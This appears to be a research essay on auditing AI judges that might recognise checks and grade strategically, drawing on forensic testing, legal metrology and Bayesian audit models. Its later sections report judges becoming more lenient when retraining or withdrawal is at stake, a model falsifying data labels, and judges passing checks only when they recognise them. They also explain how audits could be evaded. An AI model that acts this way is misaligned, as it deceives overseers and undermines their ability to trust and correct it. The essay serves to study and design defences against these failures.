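Blind testing also produces evidence slowly. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 mock cases that the Houston firearms section completed in five and a half years. The examiners never declared a match between items from different guns and never ruled out a true match, but about 40% of the comparisons were inconclusive, which the laboratory counted as satisfactory. In the 143 comparisons where the guns were different, examiners ruled out a match in 37 and called the other 106 inconclusive. Even if the 143 were independent, finding no false matches would only show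 with 95% confidence that the false-match rate was below about 2%. Many came from the same case, so they are not independent and the true upper limit is higher.

The Houston results also weaken the assumption that blind results are always worse than open ones. Houston examiners made no false matches in disguised cases, while examiners who took the 2023 open test made many. The examiners, materials and procedures all differed, so we can't infer much about the effect of blinding from this comparison.

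Some checks don't need any disguise because they use ordinary work. South Korea's surveillance programme for drug-resistant microbes has a quality control centre that repeats some of the participating laboratories' routine tests. According to *Performance of a quality control center supporting national antimicrobial resistance surveillance*, the centre randomly chooses about 5% of each laboratory's samples, usually every month, tests them independently and compares the results. A laboratory cannot give these samples special treatment if the centre chooses them after the laboratory has finished its own tests. The drawback is that this check requires a second laboratory that can do the same tests at least as well, and it misses any mistake that both laboratories make.

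### Safeguards that metrology already has

Legal metrology is the science of measurements regulated by law, such as the weight of food on sale or the volume of fuel. It has long taken cheating into account. OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023) tells the committees that draft model regulations to consider the risk of fraud when deciding how strictly to examine an instrument. The factors include the value of the goods, the defrauder's motivation and whether the device is an unattended self-service machine.

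In type evaluation, an authority examines specimens of a new design before approving it. The manufacturer must document every software function that affects the legal measurement and attest that the software contains no hidden ones. Where the risk is higher, examiners can also obtain the source code and work through it one instruction at a time. OIML explains that trying the instrument out is not enough because, if it accepts commands from other devices, examiners generally can't find an undocumented command by entering commands at random.

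Approval covers a particular version of the software, so safeguards make later changes difficult or at least visible. Manufacturers seal the housing, fit counters that nobody can reset and keep a log of every change to important settings. The instrument can also calculate a checksum, a short number derived from its program code, for comparison with the approved value. Installing a rewritten chip like those in the Mepco pumps should therefore break a seal or change the checksum.

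Altered software might report the old checksum. For higher-risk instruments, OIML gives an example in which the verifier sends a random number that the instrument must combine with the program code before calculating the checksum. A stored answer then fails, for much the same reason that random amounts defeated the Mepco program.

The legal-metrology authorities of the European Union and its free-trade partners cooperate through WELMEC, which takes a similar view. Under its *Software Guide* (2026), examiners list everything in an instrument that needs protection and check each item against a catalogue of possible attacks, including swapped parts, downloaded software and intercepted data. A manufacturer that does not use an established solution must justify its own with a risk assessment. The guide is advisory. The manufacturer also chooses who carries out the assessment, which is a weakness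 if the manufacturer has something to hide.

Inspections catch some of what approval and seals miss. Los Angeles County aimed to inspect every pump once a year but did so about every 14 months. After Mepco, officials in the area put more emphasis on undercover inspections as well as routine ones.

Proficiency testing has rules to stop people from cheating. The US regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) require laboratories to treat test samples the same way as patient samples. They also forbid laboratories to send the samples elsewhere for analysis or to discuss results with one another before the deadline. ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for organisations that run such tests, requires them to take precautions against collusion and falsified results. Laboratories have an incentive to break these rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard;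 Mycology* (2011), a score below 80% on a mycology test is unsatisfactory, and a laboratory that skips the test without an accepted reason scores zero.

The organisers of proficiency tests have incentives too. *Proficiency Testing Programs for Nonwaived Testing* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1992) allows only private nonprofit organisations, government agencies and their agents to run approved programmes for clinical laboratories. By contrast, Scurich and Albright report that the president of Collaborative Testing Services, which provides forensic tests, acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier.

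A ban on sending samples to other laboratories is easier to enforce than a rule requiring equal treatment, because sending samples leaves records. Equal treatment requires analysts to disregard their knowledge that a sample is a test, and the blood-lead results suggest that many fail to do so.

### Whether legal metrology is a better model for AI judges

A defender of the comparison between AI judges and measuring instruments can reply that thermometers were the wrong example. Legal metrologists have always worked with instruments whose owners might want false readings, and people still have good reason to trust the pump at a filling station. On this view, developers can still calibrate judges that behave strategically, but they need checks designed for fraud as well as for wear.

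The reply is right that unpredictable checks drawn from ordinary work are valuable whether a goal belongs to an instrument's owner or to the instrument itself. The same is true of reports from people who bear the consequences of a bad reading, testers independent of the party they test, and a record of which version produced each reading. A developer who checked an AI judge only on a fixed set of familiar questions would make the same mistake as the inspectors who always pumped five or ten gallons.

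Seals and checksums, however, protect an original that people have reason to trust. In the Mepco case, as the authorities described it, someone had to reprogram the chips, which leaves evidence. If an AI judge acquired a goal during training, the version the developer approved would already have that goal, so every checksum would match and every seal would be intact. None of the pump or laboratory cases shows that any current judge has such a goal.

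Examining the software fills the gap for a pump but would not for an AI judge. OIML already covers instruments that contain neural networks, including ones whose weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) change during use. In one example, the instrument calculates a checksum over all the weights whenever they change, logs it and keeps the matching file. The manufacturer must describe the network's structure, the training process and the training data. Examiners can test only a snapshot of a changing network, and OIML warns that the usual assumptions about how an instrument performs between and beyond the points tested may not hold for such networks.

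These requirements are sensible, and AI developers could adopt most of them, but they identify the network without explaining how it reaches its output. An examiner who reads a pump's program can find the instruction that treats five gallons differently from six. No one can yet read a large language model's weights this way, although researchers can identify parts of what a model computes. A checksum can show that nobody has altered the judge since its last check, but not whether the judge grades differently when it recognises a check. The developer also can't attest with much confidence that the judge has no hidden functions, because any such functions would have come from training, not from code that someone wrote.

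Tests are also harder to disguise when more cues could reveal them. The Mepco program relied only on the amount pumped, so investigators only had to vary that amount. A laboratory analyst can notice packaging, paperwork or the name of the requesting officer, which is why Houston's quality division had to fake so many details. An AI judge that reads long documents is more like the analyst than the pump, because those documents can contain many cues.

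Laboratories are a less useful guide to the kind of errors to expect from a strategic judge. An analyst who takes extra care with a test sample normally has no interest in whether a particular patient's lead level comes out high or low, so carelessness in routine work should produce errors in both directions. Mepco's errors all favoured the seller. A strategic judge's errors might also favour one outcome, in which case averaging many verdicts would not cancel them out. If the judge gave false verdicts only on the few cases that affected its goal, its errors could also be rare, and finding them by random sampling would take far more checks than the Mepco investigators made.

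Finally, legal metrology relies on penalties. Authorities can fine a company, prosecute a technician or withdraw a laboratory's certificate, and Parsons and colleagues suggest that occasional blind tests may discourage laboratories from giving test samples special care. Similar penalties could give AI developers a strong reason to look for faults in their judges, but they would not remove a goal that the developers had failed to find. Threatening to replace the judge would not remove it either, because a strategic judge could avoid replacement by grading well only when it recognises a check.

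## Whether AI judges change their verdicts when tests or consequences are visible

The laboratories in the blood-lead study did better when they knew a sample was a test. The worry that an AI judge would do the same to serve a goal of its own combines three claims: that a model can tell a test from ordinary work, that a judge's verdicts change when it knows about a test or the consequences of its grades, and that a goal explains the change. There is less evidence for each claim than for the one before it. Many researchers have measured whether models can recognize tests, though nearly always in models that were taking a test and not grading one. One study has looked directly at how stakes affect verdicts, and no published experiment seems to have isolated a goal as the cause.

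### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is the ability to recognise a test. To measure it, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation (413 did) or from real use (333 did). It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher "evaluation" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

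Li and colleagues call these models "judges", but the models only sorted finished transcripts and did no grading. Because the question draws attention to testing, they treat the result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. That holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also partly reflect style, since all the models found real-use transcripts written by Claude models more lifelike than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

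Another way is to count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Developers report such counts in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. The rate depends heavily on the material. When OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks with simulated tools, it was 9.6%. All of these figures describe models being tested, not models acting as judges.

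A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so these counts are a lower bound. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, which on its own would have looked like declining awareness, but the rate at which the models identified evaluations when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

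Researchers can look for unspoken awareness of being tested in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while running. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports signs of unspoken awareness alone in 6.5% of turns, while the model voiced awareness in 1.1%. But it is hard to know how far to trust such readings. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of the model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They could then use the sign to check methods for reading activations. They tried three families of methods, and none could reliably predict the sign.

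The trained model relied on fairly obvious cues. It marked 99.7% of the exam-style questions in the MMLU benchmark as tests, but only 5.0% of the requests for harmful help in the HarmBench benchmark. When the prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. If judges respond to similar cues, check items that look like exam questions would be the easiest to recognise as tests.

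Many measurements of awareness also depend on AI judges, which read the tested model's reasoning and decide whether it mentions a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compares such ratings with a human's. Judges that scored forty qualities in one pass rated awareness about 1 point too low on a ten-point scale.

Results are mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of evaluation awareness and saw modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often a judge recognises a check item while grading,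 so the size of this problem for calibration is unknown.

### What happens when a prompt states the stakes

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges grade differently when the consequences of their grades are visible. It used 1,520 responses to prompts from HarmBench, WildGuard (real adversarial requests) and MT-Bench (general questions). Each prompt had four responses: a good answer, a subtly flawed one, a refusal and an overtly harmful one. For a question about household chemicals, the subtly flawed response explained which mixtures give off toxic vapour but left out the precautions. Judges have the most room to be strict or lenient on subtly flawed responses like this one.

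Three judges marked each response as safe or unsafe: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning. Each judge was tested under four system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the item. The baseline prompt described the judge only as a helpful assistant. Each of the other three added one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users. This produced 18,240 judgments (1,520 responses × 3 judges × 4 prompts).

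The largest shift on the two safety benchmarks came from R1, which flagged 33.1% of HarmBench's borderline responses as unsafe at baseline and 23.3% under the deployment prompt. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, for all the borderline responses on those benchmarks. A negative number means the judge became more lenient.

| Judge | Benchmark | Flagged at baseline | Retraining | Withdrawal | Deployment |
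|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | HarmBench | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | WildGuard | 41.3% | 0.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | WildGuard | 34.9% | −1.5 | −6.5 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | WildGuard | 43.3% | −2.7 | −3.3 | −4.0 |

Gupta and colleagues also searched the 4,560 reasoning traces that R1 produced under the three added framings and found none that mentioned the framing. They conclude that inspecting a judge's reasoning is not enough to catch this bias.

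Shifts of this size would bias estimates of how often a system gives borderline responses. Suppose a developer calibrates R1 on HarmBench's good and borderline responses under the baseline prompt, then uses it under the deployment prompt on a system whose responses are half good and half borderline. During calibration, R1 flags 33.1% of the borderline responses and 9.4% of the good ones, so Youden's J is only 0.237. Under the deployment prompt, it flags 23.3% and 8.1%, or 15.7% overall. The correction formula then gives an estimate of (15.7 − 9.4) / 23.7 = 27% borderline responses, about half the true 50%. The same calculation gives 38% for each of the other two judges.

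### How strong the evidence is

The study's main weakness is that its baseline prompt has no neutral passage to match the length of the passages added to the other three prompts. Each added passage begins with the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and announces an evaluation before it names any consequence. A judge might therefore have reacted to the emphasis, the extra length or the news that this was an evaluation, rather than to the stated consequences.

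Comparing the three framings with each other avoids most of this difficulty, since they all contain similar extra text. Averaged over both safety benchmarks and all four kinds of response, the full results give shifts of −2.2 points for retraining, −1.3 for withdrawal and −1.2 for deployment. It therefore made little difference which consequence the prompt named. (Gupta and colleagues' own summary gives averages of −2.6 to −3.0, which their full tables don't support. Their summary figures for Qwen match HarmBench alone.)

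The effect also depends on the benchmark. For borderline responses, the average shift was −5.9 points on HarmBench and −1.3 on WildGuard. On WildGuard, Qwen either stayed the same or became slightly stricter. Gupta and colleagues labelled responses by how they had generated them, so some of the "incorrect" ones may be harmless. A judge that stopped flagging those would have become more accurate.

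The paper's main statistical argument is that 58 of 72 cells, each a combination of judge, benchmark, kind of response and framing, showed a shift of zero or below. It reports a probability of less than one in a thousand that this would happen by chance. However, the full tables contain 56 such cells, not 58, and 10 of them are exactly zero, which leaves 46 shifts towards leniency and 16 towards strictness. On WildGuard the split was 16 to 13. The calculation also treats the cells as independent, although each baseline figure is used for three of them. For example, Qwen flagged 10.0% of HarmBench's good answers at baseline and 7.3% under every framing, which counts as three lenient cells. HarmBench still leans clearly towards leniency, by 30 cells to 3, but the evidence that judges in general become more lenient is much weaker than the reported probability suggests.

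The drop from 33.1% to 23.3% is also not typical of R1 under the deployment prompt, which made the judge slightly stricter in five of its eight safety cells. R1's output was partly random and it judged each response once per prompt, so some verdicts would have changed on a second run even with the same prompt.

The search of the reasoning traces used keywords including "retrain", "permanently", "production" and "consequence", so it could have missed a trace that referred to the stakes in other words. Finding no matches is odd, because a model explaining why a response about drugs or weapons is dangerous could easily write "production" or "consequence" without referring to the stakes. Perhaps the search did not cover the full text of the traces. Gupta and colleagues plan to release the judges' outputs, which should let others check.

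Even if the result is right, it is weak evidence of motive. Gupta and colleagues argue that when a model's reasoning doesn't mention an influence on its verdict, this points to faking rather than ordinary sensitivity to prompts, which they expect to change the reasoning visibly too. But models often leave out what influenced them. On one set of health questions, OpenAI found that a controlled change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a rationale that appeared independent of the change.

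Finally, the prompts stated the stakes outright. A judge in ordinary use might have to infer them from a file name or the style of a task, and might not do so. The three models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to the judges developers use now.

### Evidence from other judges

Nobody appears to have published a replication, with the same judges or newer ones. The closest tests vary other parts of the context. *Section 4b*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes a test in which Anthropic told Claude models that a transcript came from Claude and checked whether they rated it more favourably. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured it by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism. This is mildly encouraging about newer judges, though knowing who wrote a transcript is different from knowing how the grade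 will affect the writer.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that irrelevant text made almost no difference to most safety judges' F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms. This is evidence against the idea that any added passage changes verdicts. However, a judge that becomes more lenient misses more harmful responses but raises fewer false alarms, and the two changes can partly cancel out in F1. Irrelevant text also lacks the emphasis of a prompt that announces a critical safety audit.

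### Why leniency does not reveal a goal

Judges became slightly more lenient on average when given the deployment prompt. Gupta and colleagues had expected them to become stricter, because passing an unsafe model would expose millions of people to it. The result is some evidence that the judges weren't weighing the risk to users.

The judge could be trying to protect the graded model, since a high score gets that model deployed. The result fits equally well with a general disposition, learned in training, to soften verdicts whenever a prompt makes them sound important, whatever the consequence is. A high score was better for the graded model in all three framings, so both explanations predict leniency in each one and the experiment cannot distinguish them.

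Some results don't fit the idea that the judges plan to protect the graded model. A judge that wanted to save the model should be most lenient when the model faces permanent withdrawal. But on HarmBench's borderline responses, all three judges shifted less under that threat than under the threat of retraining. On MT-Bench, all three flagged refusals more often under every framing, which would hurt the graded model. R1's figures there are based on about ten responses per prompt, but DeepSeek-V3's are based on 80 and rose by 3.8 to 11.3 points. This increase doesn't fit a simple disposition to be lenient either. The added text may affect different kinds of response in different ways, which would make these judges sensitive to cues without a single underlying tendency.

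AI judges are often lenient even when nobody has mentioned stakes. *OSReward* (2026) examines judges that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task on a computer. Accepting an incomplete task as a success made up two-thirds of all errors and was the most common error of every judge, though a few, including GPT-5.2, were fairly strict overall. Judges can therefore habitually give work the benefit of the doubt without a protective motive, and a prompt with a serious tone might simply strengthen that habit. Although Gupta and colleagues call the effect "evaluation faking", they favour explaining it as a disposition produced by training rather than as deliberate reasoning about consequences.

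### An experiment that could separate them

An experimenter can show that a judge responds to consequences by varying a prompt's stated consequences separately from its format. To show that the judge is pursuing a goal, the experimenter also has to create conditions in which leniency works against that goal.

That requires knowing one of the judge's preferences. The experimenter could offer the model choices between outcomes in separate sessions and keep only the preferences that stay the same when the wording changes. The experimenter could also train a preference into a copy of the model, much as Donnelly and colleagues trained in their section sign. Testing the trained copy would show whether the experiment can detect a known goal. The experimenter would then test the untrained model, which is the real subject.

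The judge would grade the same fixed responses under three prompts of equal length and emphasis. In one, high scores bring about the outcome it prefers. In another, low scores do. In the third, the grades go into an archive and affect nothing. Let H be the change in the pass rate under the first prompt and L the change under the second, both relative to the archive prompt. Then:

general leniency = (H + L) / 2

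leniency that serves the preference = (H − L) / 2

Suppose a judge's pass rate rises 6 points both when high scores would help the outcome it may prefer and when low scores would. That judge has 6 points of general leniency and shows no sign of a goal. If the rate instead rises 6 points when high scores help and falls 6 points when low scores help, the judge shows no general leniency, and the whole change serves the preference. A rise of 7 points in the first condition and 3 in the second would mean 5 points of general leniency and 2 points that serve the preference. If the judges in Gupta's study did prefer the graded model to survive, that study measured only the condition where high scores help.

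Gupta and colleagues had 150 borderline responses in each cell, too few to reliably separate effects this small. If about 10% of verdicts differ between the two prompts, an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point gap between +7 and +3 requires nearly 500. The experiment should also include answers that are clearly right and clearly wrong, which help show whether a judge has moved its threshold or lost the ability to tell good from bad. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) includes such answers when comparing judges' ratings with and without information about other people's answers.

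Activations might provide further evidence. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied 64 open-weight judges and found that when a judge picks the worse of two answers, its activations often still contain the information needed to pick the better one. If such mismatches became more common only when the wrong verdict served the judge's preference, a goal would be a more plausible explanation than confusion. This test would need pairs of answers, because reading the activations gave no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time.

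A positive result may not mean that the judge has a goal of its own. If the prompt states that low scores will fund a children's hospital, the judge may take this as a hint that the user wants low scores, and give them for that reason. Testing for an arbitrary preference that no user would be expected to share reduces this problem.

The closest published test, described in OpenAI's system card, is one Apollo ran on Astra. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm model welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. At the earlier rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels, so the explanation almost certainly made the difference. Astra may have cared about model welfare or taken the explanation as an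 instruction to be careful. A condition in which accurate labels caused the harm would help separate these possibilities, since only a model acting on the welfare concern would have a reason to falsify more. Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because it had only three days for testing and Astra often remarked that it was being tested.

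## How much a passed check proves when the judge may recognise it

Nobody knows how often AI judges recognise check items, but a developer whose judge has passed every check still has to decide how far to trust it. The developer can assume any recognition rate and use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much trust the passes justify.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 judges are strategic. (The 10% is illustrative, since no one has measured the true share.) Developers give each judge a batch of check items, and a judge passes if its error rate stays within a set limit. Honest judges pass 95% of the time, because even a good judge sometimes gets an unlucky batch. If none of the strategic judges recognise the check, they grade it like ordinary work, and half of them pass. That leaves 855 honest judges and 50 strategic ones, so the strategic share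 falls from 10% of all judges to 5.5% of those that passed.

Recognition weakens this evidence. A strategic judge that spots the check can grade carefully and pass as often as an honest one, much as the blood-lead laboratories did better on samples they knew were tests. Let h be an honest judge's chance of passing a batch, s a strategic judge's chance when it doesn't recognise the check, and d the chance that it does. A strategic judge then passes with probability dh + (1 − d)s. Dividing by h gives the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a pass is for a strategic judge and for an honest one. If the judge passes n batches, and recognising one has no bearing on whether it recognises the next, then:

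likelihood ratio = [(d h + (1 − d) s) / h]^n

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. A 10% chance that the judge is strategic means odds of 1 to 9. If d is 0.5, the ratio is 0.725/0.95 = 0.76 for one batch and 0.067 for ten. After ten batches, the odds fall to 0.067/9 = 0.0074, a probability of about 0.7%.

### When one cue gives away every batch

Independence is a generous assumption. Batches of the same kind often share a cue, such as exam-style formatting, and a judge that has learned the cue will recognise all of them. In the extreme case the judge recognises either every batch or none. With probability d the passes then prove nothing, and with probability 1 − d they count in full:

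likelihood ratio = d + (1 − d)(s/h)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not, so the ratio never falls below d. The table shows the probability that a judge is strategic after it has passed every batch, assuming a prior probability of 10%.

| Chance of recognition (d) | Independent, 10 batches | Independent, 50 batches | All or none, 10 batches | All or none, 50 batches |
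|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | below 0.01% | 0.02% | below 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | below 0.01% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 6.4% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A developer who is unsure of d faces a similar floor even if recognition is independent. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that d is 0.5 and a 20% chance that it is 1. Ten passes bring the probability down to 2.7%, but further passes can never bring it below 2.2%, because a judge that recognises every check would pass them all.

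The bottom row of the table illustrates a theorem in Santos-Grueiro (2026), *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If a model's behaviour can depend on signs of evaluation, a finite set of passed tests can't establish that the model is aligned, meaning that it follows its intended norms everywhere. The tests show only that it belongs to a class of models that comply when tested. Santos-Grueiro adds that tests remain informative, as the upper rows show. If the model recognises only some tests, passing them can still reduce a 10% suspicion to well under 1%.

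In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found a similar limit in police line-ups. They used earlier experiments in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then allowed a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, so that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. On these figures, starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses, so no number of them can establish guilt with 95% certainty. As more witnesses agree, the probability falls back towards 50%, because a long unanimous run is more likely in a biased line-up than in a fair one.

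The same reversal could happen with a judge that takes extra care over checks. Suppose it recognises all the batches or none, each with probability one half, and passes 99% of the batches it recognises. The first few passes would lower the suspicion, but it would be back above 10% after 17 in a row and about 30% after 50. A spotless record is therefore worth investigating, though the calculation assumes that the developer knows how often an honest judge passes. If honest judges also pass 99% of the time, a long run of passes is not suspicious.

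### Why a new kind of check is worth more than another batch

If one cue lets the judge recognise every check of a given kind, the developer should use a different kind for the next batch. Suppose the judge has a 50% chance of recognising each kind, independently of the others. Passing ten batches of one kind then leaves a 5.3% chance that the judge is strategic. Passing five batches each of two kinds leaves 2.9%, two each of five kinds leaves 1.2%, and one each of ten kinds leaves 0.7%. All four options use the same number of human labels.

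The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann show in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that using a different instrument for the second test isn't always better. They model an instrument that is either fully reliable or reports at random. If a random instrument would rarely give a positive report, a second positive from the same instrument can be stronger evidence than one from a new instrument, because two positives suggest that the instrument is reliable. This exception doesn't apply here. Each kind of check is an instrument for testing the judge, and a check that the judge has recognised gives a positive report about 95% of the time. When unreliable instruments give positive reports more than half the time, a second positive in their model is always stronger evidence if it comes from a new instrument.

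However, their model overstates how much a long run of consistent reports proves. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* criticises it for leaving out systematic bias, so that such a run never counts as suspiciously consistent. A check that the judge always recognises has this kind of bias.

How much a new kind of check adds depends on whether the same judges recognise both kinds. If a judge that recognises the first kind has an 80% chance of recognising the second, two kinds can't bring the suspicion below 4.3%, compared with 2.7% if the two are unrelated. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured evaluation awareness in open language models in several ways and found at least three weakly related traits, with only one of 15 correlations between the measures reaching statistical significance. This is somewhat encouraging, because it suggests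 that a model that does well on one measure may do badly on another. But a correlation can fail to reach significance because a study has too few models, and these results don't show whether a judge that recognises exam questions also recognises mock cases taken from real work.

### Checks as a deterrent

So far the calculation has treated the strategic judge's behaviour as fixed. A judge that responds to consequences might also grade more honestly because it expects checks. Suppose it gains g from a misreport that nobody catches and loses L if developers catch it, perhaps because they would replace it. If it believes that the chance of a check is q, its expected gain from misreporting is (1 − q)g − qL. This is positive only if:

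q < g / (g + L)

With g = 1 and L = 19, the threshold is 5%. A judge that expects developers to check more than one verdict in 20 does better by grading honestly, even though most misreports would go unnoticed.

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trace it to a 1968 paper by Becker, who treated an offence as a choice that weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) adds the cost of producing each kind of report. If honest grading takes more effort than a false verdict, the effort saved adds to the temptation. An extra cost of 0.5 would raise the threshold here from 5% to 7.5%. (The paper's final inequality has the two costs the wrong way round, but the correct version follows from its own payoffs.)

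The judge is deterred by the probability it assigns to the current item being a check, which may be much lower than the overall share of checks. Suppose 10% of all items are checks, and the judge recognises 80% of them and never mistakes real work for a check. Of every 100 items, 92 look real to it, and only two of those are checks. Its chance of being caught on those 92 items is about 2%, well below the 5% threshold, so it gains by misreporting. To deter it, developers would have to make about 21% of all items checks, and making the checks harder to recognise might well take less work.

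A larger penalty also lowers the threshold, but it can weaken checking. Agarwal and colleagues model a "solver" that may misbehave and an auditor that has to pay for each audit. At the one point where neither gains by changing its behaviour, a larger penalty for the solver means that the auditor checks less often and saves money, while the solver misbehaves as often as before. They note that this balance is generally unstable, and they instead keep adjusting both sides' rewards during training. A developer could also avoid the problem by committing to a fixed audit rate and keeping to it even when the judge seems to be doing well.

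Audits also wrongly accuse some judges. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which models people who alter their data to satisfy a classifier, concludes that because audits have false positives, the best intensity is the lowest one that deters gaming. This advice is hard to apply to an AI judge because nobody knows its g or L, or whether it has either, so a developer would need to leave a wide margin for error when setting the intensity.

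It is also unclear whether deterrence describes current models. Agarwal and colleagues call a behaviour "incentivized" when the training signal makes it more likely, and do not assume that the model reasons about rewards. Training penalties could therefore make a judge more accurate even if it had no beliefs about audits. A judge that already has a goal would have to believe the developer's stated audit rate to be deterred, and might behave well only while it believed it.

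### Auditing verdicts after the judge has given them

Developers can avoid most of the recognition problem by choosing which verdicts to check only after the judge has given them, as the South Korean quality centre does with routine laboratory tests. They record the judge's final verdicts on ordinary work, then draw a random sample and obtain trusted answers for it.

Audits also provide a separate score for ordinary work, which no number of checks can. Developers need this score to find out whether a model behaves differently in tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves that a score averaged over test-like and ordinary conditions can't reveal a difference between the two. If the two conditions are mixed equally, a model that is always right in tests and always wrong in use has the same average as one that is right half the time everywhere. The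 paper gives the example of a model that schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%.

Suppose a judge misreports 2% of its verdicts and developers audit 5% of them at random. Each verdict then has a 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 chance of being a misreport that someone audits. Over 1,000 verdicts, the chance of catching at least one is:

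1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 = 63%

To raise the chance of catching the judge misreporting to 95%, developers could audit 15% of the verdicts or keep auditing 5% until the judge had given about 3,000. If the judge misreported only one verdict in 1,000, auditing 5% of 1,000 verdicts would have about a 5% chance of catching it.

These figures assume that auditors can tell a misreport from an honest mistake, which is often impossible. If an honest judge gets 10% of verdicts wrong and a strategic one gets 12% wrong, an audit of 50 verdicts should find five errors by the honest judge and six by the strategic one. Telling the two apart reliably (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm) would take about 1,500 audited verdicts. Auditors do better if they look for patterns, such as errors that all favour the same system.

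The audit also requires a trusted answer. If half the misreports are about work that no person can assess, the 63% falls to 39%. A judge that can tell which work people can check could misreport only on the rest, and the audit would catch none of those misreports.

How developers choose what to audit also matters. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that report how much each part of an input influenced their answer. A checker can test such a report by changing a part and seeing whether the answer changes, but can run only a few tests. If it tests only the parts that the model calls important, a model that calls nothing important escapes testing, while honest reports lose points whenever a small test gives a noisy result. In an experiment with explicit payoffs, five commercial models switched almost completely between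 hiding the influences and reporting them truthfully as the audit rule changed. The experiment shows that models can follow such incentives when told what they are, but not whether models would work them out for themselves.

A developer who reviews only the verdicts that a judge marks as uncertain creates the same loophole, because the judge can avoid review by claiming to be confident. Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving part of the audit budget for checks made regardless of what the judge reports. The rest can depend on the verdict, as long as lying doesn't make an audit less likely. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models a principal who commits in advance to a separate audit probability for each report. If the judge may be tempted to approve bad work, developers can audit approvals more heavily than rejections, so that lying brings more scrutiny.

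### Rare cases with high stakes

A strategic judge may also grade honestly almost all the time and misreport only when a lot depends on the verdict. If the gain in such a case is 100 and the loss is still 19, the deterrence threshold rises from 5% to 84%. Developers can't increase the loss to match, because replacing the judge is about the worst they can do to it. Ordinary checks reveal little about such a judge even if it recognises none of them. If it passes 94% of batches and an honest judge passes 95%, ten passes lower the probability that a judge is strategic only from 10% to 9.1%.

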